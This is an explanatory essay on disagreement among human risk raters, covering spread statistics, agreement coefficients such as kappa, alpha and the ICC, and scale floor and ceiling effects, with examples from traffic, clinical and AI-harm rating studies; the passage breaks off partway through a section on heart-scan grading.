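# Why People Agree About Some Risks and Disagree About Others: Spread in Human Risk Ratings and What It Means for a Reference Standard

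## What does it mean to disagree about a risk?

A risk rating is a person's judgement, on a fixed scale, of how risky something is. Traffic researchers collect such ratings for photographs and video clips, clinicians make them about patients, and technology companies pay people to make them about posts and conversations. The scenario is the picture, case file, text or other material that the rater judges. When several people rate the same scenario, their ratings may be nearly identical or may span the whole scale. Anyone who wants to use the ratings needs to know how closely they agree, and preferably why.

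Three hypothetical driving scenes show the difference. Ten hypothetical drivers rate each scene from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). In the first, the road ahead is straight, dry and empty. In the second, a child has run out a few metres in front of the car and the driver has not braked. In the third, a pedestrian stands at the kerb looking at a phone while the car approaches.

| Invented scene | Ratings from ten invented drivers |
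|---|---|
| Empty straight road | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Car about to hit a child | 10, 10, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 10, 10 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb with a phone | 2, 7, 4, 8, 3, 5, 9, 1, 6, 5 |

The averages are 0.4 for the empty road, 9.8 for the child and 5.0 for the pedestrian. The average fairly describes nearly everyone's view of the empty road and the child, but only two of the ten drivers' views of the pedestrian. The driver who gave the pedestrian a 1 would presumably brake differently from the driver who gave a 9.

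Real ratings can look much like this. *ViDAS* (Gupta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) asked people to rate the danger in 100 YouTube videos from 0 to 10, and printed ten ratings for each of two videos. A boy juggling three balls got a 1, a 2 and eight zeros. A controlled demolition of two high-rise buildings got 5, 0, 9, 9, 7, 4, 10, 5, 8 and 2. The researchers suggest that some viewers assumed nobody was near the buildings, while others felt the event was dangerous anyway.

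### What goes into the number

Engineers and statisticians often use "risk" to mean something that does not depend on the observer. *roadscene2vec* (2021), which presents a software tool for analysing road scenes, distinguishes objective risk, the probability of an accident estimated from statistics, from subjective risk, the driver's own perception. A risk rating records subjective risk, even if the rater is trying to estimate objective risk, because nobody can determine an accident rate from a photograph.

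A risk rating can reflect at least three judgements: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and whether that much risk is acceptable. Researchers differ in which of these they ask about. Sivak, Soler and colleagues (1989), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Driver Risk-Perception*, showed slides of traffic to 320 drivers in four countries and used a seven-point scale from "minimum risk" to "high likelihood of an accident". A driver who took the top label literally would give a near-certain dented bumper a 7 and a very unlikely fatal crash a 1 or a 2. De Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, asked 1,378 people how risky they would judge a situation "as a driver", from no risk to extreme risk, and let them decide what "risky" meant. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* uses data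 from Song and colleagues, who had 48 licensed drivers rate 1,376 road videos on a slider from "very safe" to "very hazardous". Those labels refer to neither likelihood nor severity.

When the wording lets people decide how to weigh probability and severity, severity seems to count for more. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, showed viewers 40 videos of automated cars, each cut 0.4 seconds before something went wrong. Viewers answered three questions on seven-point scales: how probable an emergency was, how dangerous it would be if it happened, and how risky the situation was overall. In a regression predicting overall riskiness, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the other stays fixed, dangerousness had a weight of 0.770 and probability a weight of 0.299. The researchers averaged the ratings of each video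 before the analysis, so these weights describe a typical viewer. Individual viewers may weigh the two factors quite differently, and that alone would be enough to make their ratings diverge.

It is also unclear how well people separate the likelihood of harm from its severity. For *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) showed 340 people videos of robots and asked separately how likely a robot was to hurt someone and how severe the injury might be. A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, put the likelihood and severity questions in the same group. The researchers also argue that safety and danger are not simple opposites, because people rarely notice that they feel safe until they begin to feel unsafe. If that is right, a slider from "very safe" to "very hazardous" treats two rather different feelings as opposite ends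 of one scale.

Acceptability is the ingredient researchers ask about least directly. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) comes closest to a direct question. Three people watched 820 five-second stretches of video, most from dashcams. They rated the risk in each on five levels, from none to critical, and decided whether to issue a warning at that moment, which amounts to deciding that the risk is too high to let pass. Pairs of raters chose the same risk level 58.7% of the time and made the same warning decision 81.9% of the time. Part of that gap exists because two people match by chance more often when choosing between two options than among five (agreement coefficients correct for this). But part of it may be real, because someone who rates a scene "medium" and someone who rates it "high" can both think the driver needs a warning.

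### Same facts, different numbers

Two drivers could agree on all the facts about the pedestrian with the phone and still rate the risk differently. Suppose both put the chance that the pedestrian steps out at about one in five hundred, and both expect a serious injury if it happens. One rates the scene a 3 because the pedestrian is unlikely to step out. The other rates it a 7 because they think a driver should not accept even that small a chance of a serious injury. More facts about the road would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

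De Winter and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they designed their study. If a driver in a video brakes while approaching a busy junction, one viewer can reasonably rate the risk low because the driver has dealt with it, and another can reasonably rate it high because the junction is busy. Both saw the same braking, but they disagree about whether the rating should include the driver's response, which the question left unclear. This was one reason the researchers chose still photographs.

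Conversely, two people can give the same rating and mean different things by it. A 5 can stand for a probable scrape in a car park or an improbable head-on collision. The same rating can also describe dangers that develop differently over time. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) compares overall ratings with reconstructions of how the sense of risk rose and fell during each clip, and finds that a short, sharp danger and a long, moderate one can get comparable ratings. Identical ratings are therefore weaker evidence of a shared view than they appear to be.

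### Four statistics

Most of the research on disagreement rests on the mean, the variance, the standard deviation and the correlation. A very small example covers all of them. Three people rate four scenes:

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The mean is the ordinary average, which for Scene 1 is (1 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 2. The variance measures how far the ratings lie from the mean by averaging their squared distances from it. The distances here are −1, 2 and −1, their squares are 1, 4 and 1, and the variance is 6 / 3 = 2. (Many statistics programs divide by one less than the number of ratings, which makes little difference for a large panel.) The variance is in squared rating points, which are hard to picture, but its square root, the standard deviation, is in ordinary rating points. For Scene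 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a typical rating lies between one and two points from the average.

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the scenes one person rates above their own mean are also the ones another person rates above theirs. It is calculated by multiplying the two people's distances from their own means on each scene, averaging those products over all the scenes, and dividing by the product of the two standard deviations. Ana's mean is 3 and Ben's is 6, but their distances are identical (−2, −2, 2, 2), so every product is 4 and the average is 4. Both standard deviations are 2, so the correlation is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1. Ana and Carla have the same mean, but their products are 4, −4, −4 and 4, which average to zero, so their correlation is zero.

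Ana and Ben never give the same number, but they rank the scenes in the same order. Ana and Carla give the same number for half the scenes and have the same average, but knowing one person's ratings doesn't help predict the other's. Whether Ana disagrees more with Ben or with Carla depends on what the ratings are for.

*DisaBench* (2026) found a pattern close to the case of Ana and Ben when it had four people rate how harmful various prompts about disability were. The raters' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the prompt categories by harm correlated at 0.99. People agreed less about how to order traffic photographs. De Winter and colleagues correlated each participant's ratings with the whole group's average ratings, and the typical correlation was only 0.41. For about one participant in twenty, it was around zero or below, which means that their ordering of the photographs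 was unrelated to the group's or ran slightly against it.

### Consensus, divided and ambiguous scenarios

Spread is how far apart different raters' ratings of the same scenario are, and its most common measure is the standard deviation. The invented ratings have standard deviations of 0.7 for the empty road, 0.4 for the child and 2.4 for the pedestrian. The ten printed ratings of the real demolition video have a standard deviation of 3.1.

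A consensus scenario is one with small spread, whether people rate it safe or dangerous. The empty road and the child are both examples. A divided scenario is one with large spread, like the pedestrian or the demolition. No natural cut-off separates small spread from large, so researchers who sort scenarios this way have to pick one.

"Divided" describes the ratings, whatever their cause. A scenario is ambiguous if its picture or description supports more than one interpretation of what is happening. The demolition video is ambiguous because viewers cannot tell whether anyone is standing near the buildings. Still photographs of traffic are ambiguous about speed. In the study by de Winter and colleagues, the image with the highest average rating showed a car approaching from the front. The researchers think it would probably have looked less risky if people had been able to see that the camera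 car was almost stationary.

Ambiguity is one cause of divided ratings, but it is easily mistaken for the only one. People can disagree even when a scenario is clear, as in the version of the pedestrian example where both drivers accept the same odds and the same injury but still write 3 and 7. They can also agree about an ambiguous scenario if they happen to settle on the same reading or if every reading leads to much the same number. For example, a photograph of a car stopped on a railway line may leave it unclear whether the engine has failed or the driver has fainted, but hardly anyone would give it a 2. One way to test whether ambiguity is causing the division is to add the missing information and collect the ratings again. If the ratings move closer together after a caption explains that the pedestrian is waiting for a taxi, ambiguity was the cause, but if they stay scattered, the division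 has another cause.

### The pattern to explain

The invented scenes follow a pattern that people who work with risk ratings often describe, in which raters agree about what is clearly safe or clearly dangerous and disagree about what lies in between. The juggling and demolition videos fit this pattern, and so does HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that annotators sorted into normal, offensive and hateful. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts, and posts with the middle label, "offensive", were over-represented among the disagreements. In the clips that Vasileva used, the middle is a period before the moment that the dataset marks as the start of the hazard. Before that moment, at least one of the three raters called for a warning on 52% of the dashcam accident clips, but all three did so at the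 same moment on only 14%.

There is less evidence that people agree about serious risks. Gupta and colleagues write that videos with low spread tend to show clear, easily identified risks, but their example is the juggler, who is in almost no danger. In *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026), people saw street scenes with the risk band an AI model had assigned and said whether they agreed. They agreed for 87.2% of the scenes marked safe, and the figure fell with each higher band, to 61.3% for those marked high risk. These figures measure agreement with the model, which may have been too cautious (people chose a lower band in 54 of the 82 disagreements), so they do not establish that people disagreed with one another. They are still a reason not to assume that people agree about danger.

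Where the pattern does hold, it has three possible explanations. It may come from the scale, because nobody can answer below 0 or above 10, so people with different opinions can give the same extreme rating. It may come from the scenario, because a distracted pedestrian leaves much more to interpret than an empty road. Or it may come from the raters, who differ in how cautious they are and in the threshold at which they stop calling something safe and start calling it dangerous. All three could apply at once, and their relative importance could well differ between traffic photographs and hateful posts.

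The mix of reasons for disagreement matters most to someone who needs a reference standard, the set of answers used to score a new rater, a test or a machine. Items that divide raters are too common to set aside as oddities. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings used to check automated graders (they concern quality, not risk), and on every criterion more than a third of the items fell short of high consensus. If raters split because a photograph hides a car's speed, better photographs may fix the standard. If they split because they accept different amounts of risk, better photographs won't resolve the disagreement, and choosing a single correct answer means siding with some raters over others.

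Averaging the ratings does not avoid the choice. Gupta and colleagues treated the average human rating of each video as the truth and scored language models by the squared distance from it. The average for the demolition was 5, so a model that answered 9 would have a squared error of 16, and one that answered 0 would have a squared error of 25, although two of the ten printed human ratings were 9 and one was 0. A model that answered 5 would get a perfect score for an answer that two of those ten people gave.

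## How is disagreement among raters measured?

Researchers use "agreement" for two different statistics, and one can be high while the other is low. The first is calculated from the ratings of a single scene, such as the pedestrian with the phone, and measures how much people disagree about that scene. The second is calculated from the ratings of the whole set and measures how reliably a panel can tell dangerous scenes from safe ones.

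### One scenario at a time

Suppose two panels of ten people each rate a scenario from 1 (safe) to 5 (very dangerous). In panel A, five people answer 2 and five answer 4. In panel B, six people answer 3, and the other four answer 1, 2, 4 and 5. Both panels have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The table shows five measures of spread for each panel. In the formulas, n is the number of raters, c is the number who chose a particular category, and p is c/n.

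| Measure | Formula | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Square root of: sum of squared distances from the mean / n | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean absolute deviation | Sum of distances from the mean, ignoring sign / n | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean difference between pairs | Sum of the gaps between all pairs of raters / number of pairs | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Share of pairs in exact agreement | Sum of c(c − 1) over the categories / n(n − 1) | 44% | 33% |
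| Entropy | −Sum of p × log₂(p) over the categories | 1.0 bit | 1.8 bits |

The standard deviation is sensitive to outliers because it squares the distances from the mean. In panel B, the two people who answered 1 and 5 account for 80% of the variance, so the panel has the same standard deviation as one split evenly, even though six of its members gave identical answers. The mean difference between pairs is the expected gap between the ratings of two members picked at random. It is probably the easiest of the five measures to explain to a layperson, but it has the same value for both panels.

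Exact agreement and entropy depend only on how many people chose each category, not on how far apart the categories are. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess a rater's answer. Panel A's entropy is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, because its raters split evenly between 2 and 4. Both measures would be the same if the raters had split evenly between 1 and 5, or between 2 and 3.

Panel A is more united than the other panel when measured by exact agreement or entropy, but more divided when measured by mean absolute deviation. The other two measures show no difference between the panels. None of the five numbers shows that panel A consists of two camps, but this is clear from the counts in each category (0, 5, 0, 5, 0 for panel A and 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 for the other panel).

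Organisational psychologists often compare the variance with what random answering would produce. The usual index, as O'Neill (2017) explains in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, is

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance) / (variance of random answers)

If everyone picks among K categories with equal probability, the variance of the answers is (K² − 1) / 12. This variance is 2 on a five-point scale, so both panels get an r_wg of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 10, the variance is 10. The ten printed ratings of the demolition video have a variance of 9.7 and therefore an r_wg of 0.03, so those viewers differed about as much as if they had picked their ratings at random.

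Many researchers want an r_wg of at least 0.70 before they will average a group's ratings. O'Neill traces that threshold largely to a 1987 phone call. The amount of agreement it requires also varies between papers, because some researchers replace the variance of random answers with the largest variance the scale allows, which is 4 on a five-point scale. With the same ratings, this change raises r_wg for both panels from 0.5 to 0.75.

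When ratings spread more widely than random answers would, r_wg falls below zero. This usually means that raters have clustered near both ends of the scale, and the common practice of resetting negative values to zero hides that. *Instrument for stress-related job analysis for hospital physicians* (Keller, Bamberg and colleagues, 2013) measured how far physicians in the same department agreed about their working conditions. Of its 728 agreement values, 28 fell outside the range from 0 to 1 because the physicians differed more than random answering would predict. The paper attributes this to chance. That may be right, but these values were concentrated in the topics with the least agreement in general, such as having to hide one's feelings at work. A real split into opposing groups would also appear in those topics.

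Another index, the coefficient of variation, divides the standard deviation by the mean, which can make sense for quantities like weight but is misleading on a risk scale. For the invented driving scenes, it is 1.7 for the empty road, 0.5 for the pedestrian and 0.04 for the child, so the drivers appear to disagree most about the empty road. If the same drivers had rated safety instead, with 10 as the safest answer, they would appear to disagree most about the child.

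### A whole set of scenarios

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who sort the same scenarios into categories. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of scenarios that both raters put in the same category. Pₑ is the share they would be expected to agree on if each assigned the labels "safe" and "dangerous" at random, keeping their own proportions of each. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

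Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For each scenario, it takes the share of rater pairs in exact agreement, as in the table above. It then averages these shares over all scenarios and compares the result with the share expected from how often raters chose each category overall. It requires the same number of ratings for every scenario.

In their basic forms, both kappas count a 1 against a 2 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classes the use of unweighted kappa on ordered ratings as an error. Weighted kappa fixes this for two raters by giving partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha fixes it for any number of raters, and also copes with missing ratings:

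α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same scenario, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole collection. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For numerical ratings, the usual choice is the squared difference.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For risk ratings, that is

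ICC = (variance between scenarios) / (variance between scenarios + all other variance)

Single-rater reliability is the share of the variance in individual ratings that comes from raters agreeing that some scenarios are riskier than others. If it is 0.3, 30% of the variance comes from the scenarios and 70% comes from differences between raters and from chance.

The ICC comes in several versions that can give very different results, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its version is reported. In the earlier example, Ben rated every scene exactly three points higher than Ana did. The consistency version removes each rater's average first and gives 1.00. The absolute-agreement version counts the three-point gap as disagreement and gives 0.54. The one-way version, which ignores who gave which rating, gives 0.41. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three. If they are nearly equal,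 no rater is consistently higher than the others. If consistency is clearly larger than absolute agreement, they advise reporting both and regard the one-way version as misleading.

### Why the mix of scenarios matters

Kappa, alpha and the ICC all compare disagreement about the same scenario with the variation across the whole set, so their values depend on which scenarios the researcher included. In the invented driving example, the ten drivers' ratings of the empty road, the child and the pedestrian have an alpha of 0.86. If the same drivers instead rated three empty roads, and each road got the ratings that the first one got, alpha would fall to −0.07, even though no two drivers would ever be more than two points apart. Alpha would fall because ratings of the same road would differ about as much as ratings of different roads, so the ratings wouldn't help tell the roads apart.

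Psychologists encounter the same problem when they measure people. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. *The reliability paradox* notes that one large project replicated this effect in 100% of attempts, but that a consistent effect does not imply a consistent ranking of individuals. If nearly everyone shows an effect to a similar degree, there is little variation between people to measure. Likewise, if everyone finds all the scenes in a set similarly dangerous, there is little variation between scenes to measure.

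Kappa falls when one answer is rare, even if raters make errors at the same rate. Suppose two raters sort 1,000 scenes into safe and dangerous, and each independently misclassifies one scene in ten. If 500 of the scenes are dangerous, the raters agree on 82% of them, expected chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.64. If only 50 are dangerous, the raters still agree on 82%, but each answers "safe" 86% of the time. This raises expected chance agreement to 76% and lowers kappa to 0.25.

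Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report an extreme case in which similar levels of agreement produced very different kappas. Three evaluators assessed 57 clinical trials. Agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.74 on whether a trial was of good quality, where both answers were common. Agreement was 84% but kappa was 0.04 on whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, where nearly every answer was "individuals".

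They recommend always using a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the second question. AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently, as the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories divided by one less than the number of categories. This makes the correction small when one answer dominates, but AC1 still depends on the mix. For the two raters with 1,000 scenes, it rises from 0.64 to 0.76 as dangerous scenes become rare, even though the raters are no better.

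The low kappa also reflected real disagreement. The three evaluators answered "communities" ten times in total, and the published figures imply that two of them gave that answer for the same trial only once. They agreed that such trials were rare but almost never agreed on which ones they were. If the rare answer is "dangerous", agreement about which scenes are dangerous may be the whole reason for collecting the ratings, and AC1 would hide a lack of it.

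Harm ratings of AI systems often have this lopsided shape. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of responses from eight AI models to prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Raters used five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The study reports exact agreement, alpha and AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Four of the eight models show the range:

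| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Raters gave identical ratings more often for Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses than for Pixtral 12B's, and AC2 was also higher for Claude. Alpha was lower for Claude because most of its responses got the lowest rating. Ratings of different responses were therefore usually close together, and small disagreements about the same response were large by comparison. Pixtral's ratings had about five times the variance. Ford and colleagues call the reliability "generally strong", which is fair if that means raters gave similar numbers. But the low alphas for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5 suggest that raters often failed to pick out the same few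 harmful responses, so an AC2 of 0.96 is not good evidence that the ratings can be used to find them.

A lopsided mix of ratings doesn't guarantee a low alpha, as GPT-4o's results show. In 63% of the ratings of its responses, raters chose outright refusal to answer. Refusals are easy to recognise, and raters presumably agreed about which of the remaining responses were harmful.

Comparisons are more reliable when the same people rate the same scenarios on several questions. Che, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze*, showed 96 people street-view photographs for seven seconds each and asked how safe, wealthy and boring each place looked. Five people rated each of the 2,248 photographs. After the researchers grouped the ratings into low, neutral and high, alpha was 0.50 for "wealthy", 0.37 for "safe" and 0.17 for "boring". The confidence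 intervals extend only about 0.02 either way, so sampling error does not explain the order. People evidently agree more about which streets look wealthy than about which look safe.

The absolute alphas are less informative. Che and colleagues chose photographs to cover the full range of scores from an earlier survey. An ordinary sample of streets would probably include more with middling scores, and the same raters would then have lower alphas.

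This is also why verbal labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement deserve little weight. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa values from different studies can be compared only roughly. They suggest reporting two or more coefficients, which should point in the same direction, though for the harm ratings they don't always. James recommends reporting a measure of spread alongside the coefficient, which would at least show whether a low alpha comes from scattered ratings or from scenarios that are all alike.

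### From one rater to a panel

Researchers rarely rely on one person's rating. They usually average several, and the average is more stable than any of the ratings in it. The reliability of the mean is how closely the average of one panel would match the average of another panel of the same size. Averaging k ratings leaves the variance between scenarios unchanged and divides the rest by k, provided the raters' errors are independent. If R is the single-rater reliability, it follows that

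reliability of the mean = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. If alpha is used as the single-rater reliability in the street-view study, averaging five raters raises reliability for "safe" from 0.37 to 0.75. Reaching 0.90 would take 16 raters for "safe" and 44 for "boring". In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of people grading answers, alpha for one annotator's grade is 0.57 and the reliability of the panel means is 0.80, which is what the formula gives for three annotators.

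*Comparability of Self-Ratings and Observer Ratings in Occupational Psychosocial Risk Assessments* (Schneider, Mädler and Lang, 2019) reports a survey that asked 598 workers in 22 jobs how often various stressful conditions occurred. The single-rater reliability was only 0.15, but with about 27 workers per job, the reliability of the mean was 0.77. The formula gives a higher value, 0.83, because the published figures are averages over 48 questions with very different reliabilities. The paper concludes that the group's average is a reliable source but one worker's rating is not.

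They are right about the average, but a reliable average does not mean that the raters agree. If a thousand people split between 2 and 4 like panel A, their mean will be very close to 3. A second thousand will give almost the same mean, even though nobody in either group answered 3. A paper that reports only the reliability of the mean can make a deeply divided panel look united.

Adding questions can have a similar effect. When raters answer several questions about the same thing, researchers often use a version of r_wg that applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the number of questions. If ratings on a five-point scale have a variance of 1.5, three-quarters of what random answering would produce, r_wg is 0.25 for one question. O'Neill shows that the multi-question version gives 0.40 for two questions, 0.63 for five and 0.77 for ten. Raters who agree only a little more than they would by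 chance can therefore pass the 0.70 threshold if the questionnaire is long enough.

### How much can three ratings show?

The spread of a small panel's ratings is itself a rough estimate of how much people in general disagree. For ratings that follow a bell curve, the standard error of a standard deviation s from n raters is approximately

s / √(2(n − 1))

With three raters, that is half of s. With ten it is still about a quarter, and getting it down to a tenth takes about 50. If three people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% confidence interval starts at 0.5 and extends past the largest value that a five-point scale allows. (These figures divide by n − 1, because dividing by n would underestimate the variance by a third on average in a panel of three.)

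A small panel can be unanimous even when the population is evenly split. If half the population would answer 2 and half would answer 4, a quarter of three-person panels will be unanimous by chance. A researcher who looked only at those panels would wrongly conclude that people agree about the scenario.

It is just as easy to find differences in disagreement where none exist. Suppose every scenario in a large set is equally divisive, with a true standard deviation of 1, and three people rate each one. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the tenth of scenarios with the most spread will have measured standard deviations above 1.5, and the tenth with the least will have ones below about 0.3. A researcher could easily label the first group "divided" and the second "consensus" and look for what makes them different, when they differ only in who happened to rate them. With ten raters, the cut-offs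 would be about 1.3 and 0.7, which are closer together but still far from equal.

The dashcam study by Vasileva used three raters, and the street-view study used five per photograph. Panels of that size can support conclusions about hundreds of scenarios together, because errors in the individual estimates largely average out, but they give only weak evidence that people disagree about any particular scenario. A researcher who needs to identify the scenarios people disagree about should have new raters judge those that showed the most disagreement, and should expect many of them to show less the second time.

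## Is the agreement at the safe and dangerous ends real, or made by the scale?

A scenario can have an average rating close to 0 only if nearly everyone rates it close to 0. If half the raters thought it was deadly, its average would be near 5 and it would count as a middling scenario. Anyone who sorts scenarios by average rating will therefore find at least somewhat less disagreement at the ends than in the middle, whatever the raters think. It is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from this arithmetic and how much from real agreement.

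### The largest possible spread

Suppose a scale runs from a to b, and x is one person's rating. Since x can't lie outside the scale, b − x and x − a are both at least zero, and so is their product. If m is the mean rating, averaging that product over all the raters gives

average of (b − x)(x − a) = (b − m)(m − a) − variance

The left side cannot be negative, so

variance ≤ (b − m)(m − a)

The variance reaches this limit only if every rater picks one of the two ends of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a mean of 5 allows a variance of up to 5 × 5 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5, which happens when half the raters answer 0 and half answer 10. A mean of 1 allows a variance of up to 9 × 1 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3, which happens when nine raters in ten answer 0 and the tenth answers 10. At a mean of exactly 0 or 10, no spread is possible. On a graph of standard deviation against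 mean, the limit is a half-circle.

*Sidelining the Mean* (Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, 2018) proposes correcting for this with a relative variability index, which divides the observed spread by the largest spread possible at the same mean. A standard deviation of 2 is 2/5 = 0.40 of the maximum at a mean of 5, but 2/3 = 0.67 of the maximum at a mean of 1. By this measure, the same standard deviation means much more disagreement about a fairly safe scene than about a middling one.

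One of their examples, a set of 2,019 films rated from one to five stars, resembles a set of risk ratings because many people rated each item (at least 100 per film). The standard deviation formed an upside-down U when plotted against the mean, and its correlation with the largest possible standard deviation was 0.55. When the relative index was used instead of the standard deviation, the correlation was −0.16. Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so the limit could account for about 30% of the variation in spread between films. That is a large share for an effect of the scale alone, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

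The relative index has a serious weakness near the ends of the scale, as the three invented driving scenes show. Mestdagh and colleagues calculate the maximum spread for the actual number of ratings, which makes a big difference for small panels. For example, the ten ratings of the empty road add up to 4, so they would be furthest apart if one person answered 4 and nine answered 0.

| Invented scene | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest possible | Relative index |
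|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty straight road | 0.4 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Car about to hit a child | 9.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 5.0 | 2.45 | 5.00 | 0.49 |

According to the index, the drivers disagreed most about the child, because two of them answered 9 instead of 10. Mestdagh and colleagues know about this problem and compare their index to a magnifying glass that also enlarges errors. They suggest weighting each case by the square of its largest possible spread, so the pedestrian would count about 70 times as much as the child. They also have to leave out any case whose mean is exactly at an end of the scale, because the index would be zero divided by zero. For risk ratings, that would exclude every scenario that all the raters called perfectly safe.

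### Opinions beyond the end of the scale

The scale can also hide disagreement by cutting off opinions beyond its ends. Someone might think a car parked in a locked garage is safer than an empty road, but if they have already rated the road 0, they can't rate the garage any lower. Psychologists call a cluster of answers at the bottom of a scale a floor effect, and one at the top a ceiling effect.

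Suppose that opinions about a scene follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the scale runs from 0 to 100. If the curve is centred on 50, the scale records it almost perfectly. If it is centred on 0, half the people would go below 0 if they could, but have to answer 0. The recorded standard deviation is then

15 × √(1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 8.8

The true spread is 15 points in every row of this table:

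| Centre of true opinions | Share answering 0 | Recorded mean | Recorded standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 50 | 15.0 |
| 15 | 16% | 16 | 13.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 6 | 8.8 |
| −15 | 84% | 1 | 3.9 |

Someone who saw only the recorded figures would probably conclude that people agree about safe scenes and disagree about riskier ones.

Clipping could account for the contrast between the two YouTube videos described earlier. Suppose that opinions about the juggler were as spread out as the ratings of the demolition (a standard deviation of 3.1), but centred on −2.9. About eight viewers in ten would answer 0, the mean would be 0.3, and the recorded standard deviation would be about 0.9. The juggler's actual ratings included eight zeros and had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and ten ratings are too few to tell 0.6 from 0.9. People surely don't disagree sharply about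 the dangers of juggling, but we know that from common sense, because the ratings are compatible with both real agreement and clipped disagreement.

*Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for surveys that ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Within a country, the standard deviation of the answers is typically about 2.35. If the true standard deviation were 2.35 everywhere, clipping alone would make the recorded standard deviation vary by 0.91 points, depending on the mean.

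Some people also round their answers to 0, 5 or 10. At that realistic level of spread, rounding changed the standard deviation by at most 0.25 points in the same calculations, so clipping was the bigger problem. Rounding can still create apparent consensus when opinions are close together and near an end of the scale, because raters who privately think 8 and 9 may both write 10. How common this is among people who rate risks can't be determined from surveys about life satisfaction.

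### Answer categories of unequal width

The scale can produce agreement at its ends even if everyone's opinion falls within its range. *Floor and ceiling effects* (Haqiqatkhah, 2025) gives the example of a headache scale whose lowest answer is "No headache at all or very slight headache". People with no headache and people with a very slight one give the same answer, so the scale can't record the difference between them.

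Suppose raters judge danger on an underlying scale from 0 to 100, then convert their judgments into five categories. They all use the same thresholds of 30, 45, 55 and 70, so the end categories are 30 points wide and the middle one is only 10. Three raters place one scene at 38, 50 and 62, and they answer 2, 3 and 4. They place another scene at 3, 15 and 27, and all answer 1. Their opinions span 24 points in both cases, but they appear to agree perfectly on the second scene.

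McGill University's *Animation 1* lets users vary the width of the categories. When the end categories are wide and the middle ones narrow, the same true spread produces a larger recorded standard deviation in the middle of the scale than at the ends, so the curve of standard deviation against mean bends down at both ends.

Verbal risk scales may well have this shape. "Safe" could cover everything from a locked garage to an ordinary drive to work, while "medium" may cover a much narrower range. Splitting the broad categories would help with this problem but not with clipping, because fixing clipping requires new categories beyond the existing ends.

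### A test with heart scans

The clearest direct evidence comes from cardiology. In *Defining the real-world reproducibility of visual grading of left ventricular function*, Cole, Dhutia and colleagues (2015) tested how consistently people judge ultrasound clips of the heart. They chose 20 clips, all showing the same view, with a wide range of heart function and image quality. They showed each clip twice, in random order, to 35 ultrasound operators from three institutions, who did not know that the clips repeated.

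The operators gave each clip one of five grades (hyperdynamic, normal, mildly impaired, moderately impaired or severely impaired) and estimated the ejection fraction by eye. The ejection fraction is the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The operators had no time limit, but most spent less than a minute on each clip.

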